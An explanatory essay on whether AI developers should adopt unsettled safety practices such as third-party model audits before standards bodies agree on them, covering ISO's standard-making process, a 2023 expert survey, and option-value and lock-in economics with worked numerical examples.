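# When should an AI developer act on safety guidance before standards settle?

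## What does a developer choose between?

AI developers, the companies that train and release large AI models, get safety advice from academic researchers, industry groups, governments and their own staff. Much of it is safety guidance, which here means advice on making AI safer that no law or consensus standard yet requires. A consensus standard is a document agreed through the open procedure of a recognised standards body, such as ISO (the International Organization for Standardization). A practice is settled once experts, a standards body and the main developers agree on it and don't expect that to change soon. Few AI safety practices are settled, so developers must decide what to do with guidance that may turn out to be wrong.

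Suppose a company is six weeks from releasing a model. Researchers have long advised it to let outsiders audit its models, because outsiders may catch dangers that its own staff missed or had reason to play down. The company accepts this reasoning, but the experts it consults disagree about how much access auditors need, who should choose them, what they may publish, and which findings should delay a release. A standard that answers those questions is years away.

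On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord of voluntary safety commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Its four points centre on independent audits and internal controls (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Stan (2026) reported on 6 December, in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, that the companies would hire external auditors by 31 December, before the January dates they had set for control standards and board reviews.

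### The 2023 expert survey

In a spring 2023 survey, 98% of respondents agreed that companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) should use third-party model audits. AGI means AI that equals or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group, sent a list of 50 practices to 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society, and 51 replied. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports that every practice had a positive average on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The mean across the list was 1.39 overall, 1.54 among company staff and 1.16 among academics.

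These practices were still unsettled. The statements were abstract, which Schuett and colleagues suspect raised agreement. A respondent who wanted audits had not endorsed any particular audit. Some of the more specific statements received less support. The general idea of safety restrictions on a model's use scored 1.8, while particular ways of releasing a model, such as in stages or only through a company's own interface, scored 1.2 to 1.3. Respondents also supported pausing development if a dangerous capability was found (1.6), but exactly what a company should do at that point remained an open question. GovAI chose the experts itself, mostly people with a record in this field, and did not ask for their reasons. The replies are good evidence that specialists in 2023 thought companies should do these things, but weak evidence that they agreed on how.

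### From advice to law

Schuett and colleagues outline a process in which companies experiment, best practices emerge, standards bodies draw on those practices, and legislators write the standards into law. This process can be divided more finely into six stages.

1. Researchers recommend the practice. Third-party model audits already had a sizeable academic literature by 2023.
2. One company tries it or writes it into its own policy. Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI commissioned the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, to test the model for risky behaviour such as long-horizon planning; Anthropic later published a whole policy on severe risks.
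3. An industry body calls it best practice. The Frontier Model Forum, an alliance of leading AI companies, exists to identify such practices.
4. Several companies pledge it together, as in the White House accord.
5. A standards body agrees a text. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI.
6. Legislators make it compulsory. The European Union's AI Act places heavier duties on developers of models trained with at least 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations.

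Practices can skip stages or go through them out of order. EU legislators wrote the AI Act first and left European standards bodies to fill in the detail, and that work has run late. A single firm's design can also become the standard simply because everyone uses it. *Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025) gives the example of CUDA, Nvidia's platform for computing on its chips, which was for a time almost indispensable for training advanced models.

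A later stage does not always bring more detail. LaCasse reported on 4 December 2026, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, that companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft had signed the ten Dumfries House Principles about two months after talks began. Negotiators can agree on principles that quickly, but a standard has to specify what a company must do in terms that someone else can check.

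### How ISO makes a standard

ISO writes its information-technology standards with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) through a joint committee, JTC 1. The two bodies define consensus as general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues" from any important interest, after an effort to reconcile objections. It does not require unanimity. Mueller and Yoo consider a case in which civil-society groups make up 15% of the participants and most of them object. The committee can still declare consensus if nearly all of the other 85% agree and it has made a genuine effort to meet the objections.

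A project starts with a proposal. Under the current rules in Part 1 of the *Directives* (ISO/IEC, 2026), the national standards bodies on the relevant committee normally have 12 weeks to vote on it. Two-thirds of those voting must approve, and at least four or five, depending on the committee's size, must supply experts. These experts form a working group and write drafts until they agree on one, which the committee then circulates for comment, more than once if needed. According to ISO's guide to voting, all ISO member bodies then have three months to vote on the draft. It passes if two-thirds of the committee's participating members approve and no more than a quarter of all votes are against it. The same thresholds apply in a final two-month vote.

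ISO plans projects on tracks of 18, 24 or 36 months, starting when the committee accepts the proposal. A project that has not reached the final vote after 36 months is automatically cancelled unless its committee gets an extension, which is allowed once and can last up to a year. Before accepting a proposal, the committee may spend up to 24 months on preliminary work, partly to allow for technologies too immature to have target dates. A project that used all of this time would take more than six years.

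The best-known AI standard took nearly 40 months to develop. The AI Standards Hub's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023* page dates the start of work to 26 August 2020, the draft to 9 November 2022 and publication to 18 December 2023. British commenters had until 2 January 2023 to respond to the draft, and OpenAI released ChatGPT during that period. The standard could accommodate this change because it gives instructions for setting up and improving an organisation's management system, which vary little from one model to another. Instructions for auditing a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, would probably have become outdated much faster.

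Standards work is slow partly because it involves so many people and projects. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1's *JTC 1 Business Plan 2025* (2026), 47 national bodies and more than 4,500 experts take part in the committee's work, which covers all of information technology and includes over 500 standards in development. Industry wants standards bodies to go faster, as *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) notes, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has responded with an initiative called "Zero Drafts". But a long-time member of the JTC 1 subcommittee on information security, writing in *Updated ISO/IEC Directives*, expects the stricter deadlines that took effect in October 2026 to produce some less mature standards. The deadlines also let a hostile national body end a project by delaying it until its time runs out.

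Developers can release several models in the time it takes to write one standard. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) counts four laboratories that released major models within 25 days in November and December 2025. On 5 February 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released two more within minutes of each other. OpenAI's two models in that period, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex, came eight weeks apart. At that rate, one company would release about 19 models during a 36-month standards project. If it released one every six months, it would still release six.

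### Five options

The company with a model six weeks from release can do five things about outside audits.

| Option | What the company does | What it risks |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt now | Hires auditors, builds the access they need and makes release depend on their findings | Paying again if the eventual standard requires a different design |
| Adopt reversibly | Hires auditors for one model, on a contract with an end date | A shallower audit, because nobody builds much around a temporary arrangement |
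| Commit publicly | Publishes a promise to have its models audited | Criticism if it later changes course, even for good reasons |
| Act jointly | Agrees with rivals that all of them will do it | Delay, and terms weak enough for the most reluctant firm |
| Wait | Leaves its procedures alone and follows, or joins, the work on a standard | Harm that an audit would have prevented in the meantime |

A company can combine several of these options. It might run a trial audit on one model while negotiating a common scheme with its rivals, or delay choosing an audit design while paying for the secure computers that any design would need. Whether waiting is worthwhile depends on how the harm an audit would prevent before the standard arrives compares with the cost of adopting a design now and replacing it later.

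Much of the argument about early action treats two of the rows, adopting a practice and promising it, as one. A company can do either without the other. In 2023 Schuett and colleagues found public statements that OpenAI and Google DeepMind monitored how people used their deployed systems. They found none from Anthropic, but strongly suspected that it did the same. If they were right, Anthropic had adopted the practice and could have changed it at any time without explaining itself to anyone. The signatories of the White House accord, by contrast, made their promise in September, before adopting the practice, and gave themselves until the end of December to hire the auditors.

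The distinction matters because objections to one often don't apply to the other. The worry that a company will be stuck with a bad rule applies most to promises and to practices that are hard to undo. It hardly applies to a trial that is easy to reverse. Complaints that pledges are empty concern enforcement. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral promised shutdown mechanisms for their systems, and that the French group CeSIA thinks the text lacks adequate enforcement. CeSIA may well be right, but whether a shutdown mechanism works and whether a company should build one this year are engineering questions that don't depend on how weak the pledge is.

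### The main positions

Some researchers want developers and standards bodies to act early and revise as they learn. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, recommends having security requirements in place before vulnerable systems are in wide use and reviewing them regularly as attacks change. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) adds that while formal bodies deliberate, large companies' platforms set standards by default, and better ones are hard to retrofit afterwards. The weak point of this position is its assumption that companies will replace a practice once they have paid for it and trained people in it.

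Others would rather wait for consensus because they think immature rules waste effort and mislead. Mueller and Yoo provide much of the material for this view, although their own thesis is that open, private standards bodies are the best of the imperfect ways to govern AI, a "second-best" that works better than government regulation does in practice. They argue that adopters can choose among competing standards, whereas a regulator's mistake binds everyone. They also say that the people who build the technology write the standards, that the bodies can move faster than agencies, and that their standards can be used across borders.

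On speed, Mueller and Yoo cite the EU's AI Act, which officials had drafted around single-purpose systems and had to rewrite after ChatGPT came out. They also cite California's SB 1047, a bill that would have applied to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Within months of the governor's veto, the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 had reportedly matched leading Western models with far less computing. They concede that large firms can dominate standards bodies, that openness slows their work, and that nobody has to comply with the standards.

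They warn that a standard written before anyone has tested the practice may give "only the illusion of safety". In the 1980s ISO, with the support of many governments, planned a complete architecture for computer networks in advance, called OSI. It proved too complicated. The protocols that networks adopted instead came from the Internet Engineering Task Force, whose engineers insisted on seeing working implementations before they approved anything.

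The story is a weaker argument for waiting than it first appears. Somebody had to build those implementations, so a standards body that demands proven practices needs companies willing to try them first. The comparison with safety is also loose, because a firm that ignored the internet's protocols could not connect, whereas a firm that ignores a safety standard can still sell its model. Mueller and Yoo accept that AI systems depend much less on uniformity, though they note that firms can still face some commercial pressure to comply when customers come to expect it.

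A third camp would act only alongside rivals, since a company that slows down alone may lose ground. According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both said at the 2026 World Economic Forum that they favoured a slower pace, but worried about whether an international agreement was feasible. Companies have agreed on smaller steps. By September 2026, OpenAI had been working with both firms on safety for several weeks (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* describes a plan by the three to open their own standards body, without government oversight, by early 2027. Measures between rivals had been among the least popular in GovAI's survey. Notifying other companies before a release scored 0.4, the lowest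 on the list, and letting companies scrutinise one another scored 0.7.

The last position leaves the matter to government, because only law binds the firms that would rather not take part. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that major legislation usually takes years, while AI capabilities improve markedly from month to month. *Repurposing the Wheel* (Narayanan, Seymour and colleagues, 2023) summarises workshops where officials and industry speakers said that US workplace-safety rules can take 10 to 12 years to write. They also said that the agency that writes these rules does not intend them to be novel and relies heavily on what consensus bodies have already agreed. A developer that waits for government may therefore also be waiting for the standards bodies.

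## What is it worth to wait for better guidance?

A developer that waits for a standard accepts more risk now in return for a better-informed decision later. Economists have studied this trade-off since the 1970s, mostly for forests, roads, mines and factories. They use the term "option value" for the benefit of keeping a decision open until one knows more.

### Irreversible choices

The idea goes back to two papers. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to preserve a piece of land or develop it. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. An analyst of the time would have recommended building if the estimated average benefit exceeded the estimated average cost. That method treats the choice as now or never, but the government could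 wait five years and still build the road, and it couldn't put the old forest back after building. Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain future values with their averages take irreversible steps too often, even if they don't mind risk.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the 1974 model with two periods. In the first, a planner either develops the land or leaves it alone. At the start of the second, the planner learns how much each use is worth. A planner who has waited can then pick the better use, so the expected result is the average of the best outcomes. A planner who fixes the plan in advance can only pick the use with the best average. Option value is the difference:

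option value = E[max(preserve, develop)] − max(E[preserve], E[develop])

E stands for the expected, or probability-weighted, value. The difference is never negative, because free information can't make a sensible planner's average result worse. *Quasi-option value*, an OECD chapter on cost-benefit analysis, shows why with the example of a forest. Keeping the forest for both periods is worth 320 if its ecological value proves high and 60 if it proves low. Keeping it for one period and then farming the land is worth 140 either way. If the ecological value proves low, someone who committed to permanent preservation gets 60, while someone who waited can farm the land and get 140. Both get 320 if it proves high.

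Fisher also shows that this is formally the same as the option value in Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's *Investment Under Uncertainty*, the 1994 book that made the idea standard in business economics. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes the two: the environmental version measures the value of learning if one preserves, and the business version measures the net value of preserving when one will learn. In both versions, waiting has value only because the decision maker learns by waiting, so a developer that postpones a safeguard without expecting to learn anything gains no option value.

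### Why only bad news counts

Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, gives the example of a firm deciding when to build a factory. The factory costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever, at no running cost. Widgets sell for $100 today. Next year the price will move to $150 or $50, with equal chances, and stay there. The interest rate is 10%. If the firm builds now, the factory has an expected value of $1,100, for a profit of $300. If it waits a year and builds only if the price rises, its expected profit is $386 in today's money, so it should wait even though building now is profitable. Pindyck calculates that building now would be the better choice only if the factory cost less than $642.

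Only the bad outcome affects the timing. If the good price were $1,000 instead of $150, both plans would be far more profitable, but waiting would still be better by the same $86, because the firm ends up owning the factory in the good case under either plan. If the good price stayed at $150 and the bad price were $70 instead of $50, building at once would be the better plan.

Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, turned this into a general rule. An investor should commit now if the cost of delay exceeds the chance that the next period will reveal a mistake, multiplied by the expected size of the mistake. In the widget example, delay costs about $27 because the firm loses $100 of sales but saves $73 by paying for the factory a year later. The chance of a mistake is one half and its size is $227 in today's money, so the expected loss is $114. The difference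 between $114 and $27 is, allowing for rounding, the $86 advantage of waiting. Maoz (2004), in *More on Bernanke's “Bad News Principle”*, quotes Bernanke's claim, in the 1983 journal version of the paper, that how good the good news might be "does not matter at all".

Bernanke's main example resembles a choice between rival safety practices. Investors in a country that imports energy don't know whether a new energy cartel will last. They can buy machines that use a lot of energy, which will be more profitable if the cartel collapses, or machines that save energy, which will be more profitable if it survives. Either kind would earn money, while idle funds earn nothing, but investors may still buy neither until they know more. A developer choosing between two audit designs, each better than no audit, could reason the same way. Whether it should wait depends on what happens in the meantime.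 Bernanke's investors lose some output, whereas a developer that delays allows harm that either audit would have prevented.

Some evidence suggests that people do behave this way. *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect* (Rauchs and Willinger, 1996) reports a laboratory experiment that found strong support for Henry's result that people who expect more information later take less irreversible positions today. *Testing the Option Value Theory of Irreversible Investment* examines when Canadian copper mines added capacity and by how much. The mines' decisions fit option theory, and the statistical test rejected the textbook rule of investing whenever benefits exceed costs.

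### A two-period rule

Bernanke's comparison can be rewritten for safety guidance. The version below is an illustration, simple enough to work by hand, and makes no claim about any actual company. It has four ingredients:

- the interim benefit, B, is the expected harm that a practice prevents between now and the day the standard settles;
- the sunk cost, K, is what the developer spends on adoption and can't recover if it later replaces the practice;
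- the switching cost, S, is the extra cost of abandoning an adopted practice for a different one;
- the survival probability, p, is the chance that the eventual standard endorses the practice the developer adopted early.

Assume that adopting the standard's practice will be worthwhile once the standard exists, and ignore discounting. The developer then faces four possible outcomes.

| | Standard endorses the practice (chance p) | Standard endorses another (chance 1 − p) |
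|---|---|---|
| Adopt now | Gains B, pays K | Gains B, pays K and S, then pays for the other practice |
| Wait | Pays K later | Pays for the other practice later |

If the guess was right, acting early gains B and costs nothing extra, since the developer would have paid K anyway. If the guess was wrong, acting early still gains B, but it wastes K and adds S. The developer should therefore act now when

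B > (1 − p)(K + S).

The left side is Bernanke's cost of delay. The right side is the probability of a mistake times its size.

Suppose a model has a 2% chance each year of causing a $400 million loss. The expected loss is $8 million a year, or $16 million over the two years before a standard arrives. A safeguard that halves the risk gives B = $8 million. If p is 0.6, K is $10 million and S is $5 million, the threshold is 0.4 × $15 million = $6 million. B is above the threshold, so the developer should act.

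A developer that compared only B with K would wrongly decide to wait, because the benefit of 8 is less than the cost of 10. It will spend roughly that money on a safeguard in two years anyway, so by acting early it risks only having to pay twice. This reasoning depends on the assumption that adoption will still be worthwhile later. At 4 a year, the safeguard takes two and a half years to repay its cost of 10. If the company planned to withdraw the model after two years, it would have no reason to buy the safeguard later, and a benefit of 8 wouldn't justify buying it now.

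The answer is sensitive to every input, as changing one at a time shows.

| Change from the base case | B | Threshold | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 6 | Act |
| Standard one year away | 4 | 6 | Wait |
| Standard 40 months away | 13.3 | 6 | Act |
| Yearly chance of loss 1% | 4 | 6 | Wait |
| Survival probability 0.4 | 8 | 9 | Wait |
| Switching cost 15 | 8 | 10 | Wait |

With the other base numbers fixed, acting now and waiting are equally good when the standard is 18 months away. That is the length of the shortest of ISO's three project tracks, and ISO/IEC 42001 took more than twice as long. The two choices are also equally good when p is about 0.47, so the developer needs only a roughly even chance that its practice will survive.

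Two of the inputs are easy to misjudge. B counts harm to everyone, though the company may bear only a share of it. S depends partly on how the company adopts the practice, since a public promise can make it harder to change course later.

### When news keeps arriving

News usually arrives in pieces, such as a research result, a draft standard or another company's experience, rather than all on one day as the two-period rule assumes. In *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, McDonald and Siegel (1982) modeled gradual news by assuming that a project's value changes randomly over time, much as a share price does. They calculated how high that value must rise before a firm should pay the fixed cost and commit. For what they call "surprisingly reasonable" numbers, it can be best to wait until the benefits are twice the cost.

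In Pindyck's version of the solution, the firm should invest when value divided by cost reaches b/(b − 1), where

b = ½ − (r − d)/σ² + √{[(r − d)/σ² − ½]² + 2r/σ²}.

Here r is the interest rate, σ is the volatility of the project's value (the standard deviation of its yearly percentage changes), and d is the payout, the fraction of the project's value that its owner receives each year. A firm that waits gives up the payout, just as someone who holds an option to buy a share doesn't get the dividends, and someone who hasn't yet put up an apartment building collects no rent. The higher the payout, the more the firm loses by waiting. With no payout, the firm would lose nothing by waiting and would never invest.

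With interest at 4%, a 4% payout and 20% volatility, b is 2 and so is the hurdle: the project must be worth twice its cost. If the payout is 20%, b rises to about 9.2 and the hurdle falls to about 1.12. The formula gives these hurdles at 4% interest:

| Payout | 20% volatility | 30% volatility |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 2.00 | 2.76 |
| 8% | 1.39 | 1.78 |
| 20% | 1.12 | 1.27 |

For a safeguard, the harm that a developer or its users suffer while it waits corresponds to the payout. Suppose the safeguard from the two-period example, which prevents 4 million of expected harm a year, has a total value of 20 million over its life. Its payout is then 20%. If it costs 10 million, its value is twice its cost, well above a hurdle of 1.12 or even 1.27. A safeguard with the same total value against a danger that no present model poses prevents almost nothing this year, so its payout is close to zero and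 its hurdle is very high. On this reasoning, developers should be quick to adopt imperfect protections against harms their current models can cause, and slower to settle the details of protections against distant ones.

McDonald and Siegel also consider projects whose value may suddenly drop to zero, as when a competitor's invention makes a product useless. In their model, raising the chance of such a drop has the same effect as raising the interest rate. If investors are risk-neutral, this lowers the hurdle, because an opportunity that may vanish is less worth holding on to. Safeguards for a particular AI model are like this, because they become useless when the company retires the model.

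The formula is a better guide to direction than to exact numbers. A new standard can make a practice obsolete overnight instead of eroding its value gradually, and nobody has measured the volatility of an AI safeguard's value, though Pindyck calls 20% to 30% conservative for many commercial projects. Estimates of option value are few and vary widely even in environmental economics, where the idea began. According to the OECD, Bulte and colleagues found in 2002 that option value justified keeping more of Costa Rica's tropical forest, but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as what the forest is worth to the rest of the world. Corrigan and colleagues, in a 2008 survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, found that giving up the chance to wait and learn accounted for more than 75% of what respondents would pay on average. If the Costa Rican result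 is more typical, developers would do better to put their effort into estimating B than into refining the value of delay.

### Harm that is also irreversible

So far, the only thing the developer can't undo is its own spending. Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, points out that environmental policy involves two kinds of irreversibility. The money spent on cutting pollution is sunk, which is a reason to wait. The damage from pollution may also be permanent, so cutting pollution early brings what he calls a "sunk benefit", which is a reason to act.

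In his example, whether to act now or wait depends on how quickly the pollutant disappears. A policy costs $2 billion and ends emissions of 300,000 tons a year. Each ton in the environment does $20 of damage a year, but in ten years that figure will turn out to be either $10 or $30. By an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the policy yields a gain of $0.5 billion and should be adopted. But if 2% of the pollutant disappears naturally each year, waiting ten years saves $1.330 billion in expected policy costs and adds only $1.243 billion in expected damage, so waiting is better by $87 million. If only 1% disappears each year, the expected damage from waiting rises to $1.492 billion, and acting at once is better by $162 million.

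Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, look at cases where the irreversible step is the failure to act, "the sin of omission rather than commission". A government that limits pollution and then learns that a lake was never in danger can let the pollution resume. If it does nothing and the lake's fish die out, it may be unable to bring them back. In these cases, acting keeps options open, so the chance of learning more is a reason to act early. Similarly, an AI company that holds back a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can publish them next year, but it can't recall the copies once it has published them.

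In environmental policy, according to Sims, an economist at the University of Tennessee, the fact that spending can't be undone often matters more than the fact that damage can't be. That may be less true of AI safety practices. Installing pollution filters ties up a power station's money for decades, while an audit contract commits a developer only until the audit is finished.

Pindyck's model also implies that uncertainty about how bad things could get is no argument for hurrying, which many people concerned with catastrophic risk would dislike. If the damage per ton will turn out to be either $0 or $40, instead of $10 or $30, the average is the same and the worst case is worse, but the advantage of waiting grows from $87 million to $506 million. Bernanke's principle again explains why. If the damage proves high, the government will adopt the policy in either case, so only its potential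 regret at having spent $2 billion for nothing affects the timing.

This holds only if the government can still act usefully after getting bad news. In the example, ten more years of emissions are costly, but they don't prevent the policy from working afterwards. An AI developer can rely on the same logic if bad news will come as a warning, such as a worrying test result, but not if it will come as the accident itself. In the two-period rule, the loss of 400 million should include everything the accident would destroy, both before and after the standard arrives. If a permanent harm made the true loss 4 billion, B would be 80 million, and every threshold in the table would be far below that.

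### Standards that never arrive and odds that nobody knows

Waiting is worthwhile only if the awaited information comes. Bernanke notes that uncertainty doesn't affect the decision to invest if it won't shrink soon, and the OECD's chapter makes the same point about ignorance that delay can't remove. A developer that doubts whether a standard will appear should count the harm over the whole period it expects to go without one, which makes B larger.

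A developer that trusts each official timetable can wait too long. With the base numbers and a standard due in one year, B is 4 million and the threshold is 6 million, so the developer waits. A year later the standard has slipped by another year, the calculation is unchanged, and the developer waits again. After five such years it has accepted 20 million of expected harm to avoid an expected cost of 6 million, although each decision looked right at the time. The error is in the forecast, because a project that has slipped twice will probably slip again. The developer should use its own estimate of the date instead of the committee's.

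No one knows the value of p or the yearly chance of a serious accident either, but the rule can still narrow the question. The threshold is highest, at 15 million, when p is zero, so a developer whose B exceeds that should act however little it knows about the future standard. If B is 8 million, the developer needs to judge only whether p is above or below 0.47, which is easier than estimating p exactly. Likewise, all that matters about the yearly chance of a loss is whether it is above or below 1.5%.

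The value of waiting also depends on how firmly the developer holds its estimate. Bernanke pictures an investor's belief as an urn of white and black marbles, to which each new observation adds one marble. Suppose the share of white marbles is the developer's estimate of p. If the urn holds six white and four black marbles, three more black ones would push p below 0.47 and reverse the decision. If it holds 600 white and 400 black, that would take 286. A developer with very little evidence therefore has more to gain from waiting, provided that new evidence arrives without the developer having to act. The OECD's chapter makes a similar point, that delay may reveal the probabilities when they are unknown.

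### Learning by doing

That condition often fails. Fisher and Hanemann assume that information comes either with the passage of time or from a separate research programme, whatever the decision maker does. Bernanke noted that his model left out learning by doing, which he thought might give investors a reason to commit in some uncertain situations. *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, by Charlier, examines the extreme case in which only an irreversible commitment produces new information, using the release of genetically modified organisms as an example. The usual argument for waiting can then disappear, because a decision maker who waits learns nothing.

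A developer can learn a good deal about outside audits by reading research and following committee drafts, but it has to try one to learn how long its own engineers need to give an auditor secure access, or how many of the auditor's findings prove to be false alarms. If L is the value of what a developer learns by using a practice before the standard arrives, the rule becomes to act when B + L exceeds (1 − p)(K + S). In the case where the standard is one year away, B falls short of the threshold by 2 million. A trial would reverse the decision to wait if its lessons were worth more than that, perhaps because they prevented an expensive mistake in the permanent system.

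Karnofsky bases a strategy on learning of this kind in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, December 2024). The essay starts from how poorly anyone understands the risks of AI. Nuclear regulators can quantify a limited set of accidents that would damage a reactor core, and the US drug regulator generally requires studies of a drug's effects before approving it. By contrast, someone who asks whether AI could help a person make a biological weapon has to consider which weapons, which people and how much help, for systems that don't exist yet. Good answers may be impossible until dangerous systems exist, and research alone could take decades to mature. Karnofsky therefore finds it unrealistic to halt AI development until risk management matures, and unappealing to leave development unrestricted until then.

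Karnofsky proposes treating risk management as technology companies treat products, by releasing an early version, finding out what is wrong with it, and revising it. His early versions are if-then commitments, which are promises to apply named safeguards if a model reaches a named capability. Google DeepMind called its 2024 framework "exploratory" and expected it to change significantly. OpenAI labelled its own "Beta". Anthropic described its first policy as an early iteration, and after trying to carry it out, revised it to allow more flexibility. Such labels also make the policies easier to change, since revising a draft is less embarrassing for a company than revising a rule. Karnofsky argues that critics who fault these documents for vagueness are comparing them with rigorous commitments that nobody can write yet. In his view, the realistic alternative is to do little until the risks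 are much clearer.

He doesn't think governments can copy the method easily. A company can revise its policy whenever it likes, but each change to a law means a new political fight, perhaps with a different balance of power. He suggests that legislators require general features, such as third-party audits, and leave the details to companies, or set up expert institutes with limited powers that later governments can extend or reduce.

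The comparison with products is incomplete because a company that releases a poor product hears about it from customers within days, while a company that adopts a poor safeguard against a rare disaster may hear nothing for years. In the two-period example, with a 2% yearly chance of a loss, a developer has a 96% chance of getting through two years without an accident if its safeguard is useless, and a 98% chance if the safeguard halves the risk. Two years without an accident are therefore almost no evidence that the safeguard works. The developer does learn from use what the safeguard costs, where staff work around it, and whether it gets in the way of legitimate users. These lessons are useful but mostly about burdens, and a company that revises its policy in response to them alone will tend to make it less demanding. To learn whether the safeguard works, someone has to attack it deliberately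 and report the result.

A company that judges its own safety framework sets the threshold, runs the test, decides whether the model has crossed the threshold, and may change it afterwards, with a product launch depending on the result. Karnofsky proposes that outsiders judge companies by how often they revise their frameworks and whether they resolve the open questions they list. Frequent revision is a weak test, because a company can revise a policy to escape its requirements. Independent scrutiny of the results would be a better test, but when Karnofsky wrote, third-party oversight was still an aspiration for the companies, and they had published few revisions of any kind. Karnofsky discloses in the essay that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial stake, through her, in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

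## What does it cost to adopt a practice that turns out to be wrong?

Under the two-period rule, a developer that adopts the wrong practice loses K + S and then moves to the better one. The usual worry about early action, however, is lock-in, in which a developer keeps a practice because switching is costly, even though a better one is known. The developer could then run an inferior safeguard for years.

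Let D be the amount by which the better practice beats the old one, after the developer has paid for the better practice. A developer that counts all the harm will switch if D is larger than S, and lose S. If D is smaller, it will keep the old practice and lose D. The total loss from a wrong guess is therefore K plus the smaller of S and D. But D includes harm to the public, while S is mostly the company's own expense. A company that ignores part of the harm will keep some practices it ought to replace, and the total loss can then exceed K + S.

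### How an early choice gets stuck

Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, modelled a contest between two technologies that each become more valuable as more people adopt them. Puffert's survey of the field, *Path Dependence*, gives the numbers. At the start, technology A is worth 10 and B is worth 8 to some adopters, and the values are reversed for the others. Every ten adoptions of a technology add 1 to its value for everybody.

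At first, people choose the technology they prefer. Once A leads by more than 20 adoptions, even those who prefer B get more from A, so everyone who comes later chooses A. If the two types of people are equally common and arrive in random order, one technology is certain to get such a lead eventually, after about 440 adoptions on average, and each is equally likely to get it first.

Neither technology is better overall in that version. In a second version, everyone has the same preferences, and B starts out worse but improves faster.

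| Earlier adoptions | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 60 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of A | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 16 | 19 |
| Value of B | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 22 | 31 |

The first person picks A because it is worth 10 and B is worth only 4. That choice makes A slightly more attractive to the second person, who also picks it, and so on. After 90 adoptions A is worth 19, but B would have been worth 31 if people had chosen it instead.

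The best-known example is the typewriter keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) traces the QWERTY layout to attempts in the 1860s and 1870s to stop the type bars of an early machine from jamming. Americans owned only about 5,000 QWERTY machines at the start of the 1880s, and rival designs that couldn't jam were already on sale. Touch typing arrived late in the decade and was adapted to QWERTY from the beginning. Offices bought QWERTY machines because trained typists could use them, which gave more typists a reason to learn the layout. Between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of rival machines began offering QWERTY too.

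David gives three reasons why the keyboard layout persisted. Typists couldn't use their training on another layout, the whole system became cheaper to use as it grew, and typists couldn't recover the effort they had put into learning. By the 1890s, changing a keyboard was cheap and retraining typists was expensive, so manufacturers adapted their machines to the layout typists already knew.

An AI developer that adopts the wrong practice might be able to end an audit contract or rewrite its testing software fairly easily. Retraining the staff who prepare models for audit would take longer, and results from a new method may not be comparable with earlier results.

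Learning by doing is a reason to act early, but it can also add to the problem. Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, describe a model by the economist Robin Cowan in which each trial of a technology improves it and reduces uncertainty about its merits. Users can settle on the worse of two technologies because they have practised with it and know what to expect. A developer that tries one audit design for two years will get better at that design and learn very little about the others. It should therefore be suspicious when its own experience favours the design it already uses.

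### Moving too late or too soon

Farrell and Saloner (1986), in *Installed Base and Compatibility*, showed that industries can change standards too quickly, as well as too slowly, as lock-in theory suggests. When users move to a new standard gradually, the first to move suffer most from being incompatible with everyone else. This can make the industry change too slowly, which the paper calls "excess inertia". But each user who leaves the old standard also makes it less useful to those who remain, which can make the industry change too quickly, or with "excess momentum".

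Suppose two developers share test results in a common format, and a better format would be worth 4 to each of them if both used it. Whoever switches first spends 6 on translating results until the other follows. Their combined gain of 8 would exceed the 6 spent on translation, but the first to switch would be worse off by 2, so neither switches. Now suppose instead that one developer would gain 10 by switching alone, but the other would lose 12 as a result. The first developer switches, and together they are worse off by 2.

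Farrell and Saloner's *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (1985) found that firms can get trapped in an inferior standard when each is unsure whether the others want to change, but not when they have identical preferences and full information. Talking to one another may help when firms are unsure, so developers have a reason to share their opinions of a safety practice even if they aren't ready to adopt anything jointly.

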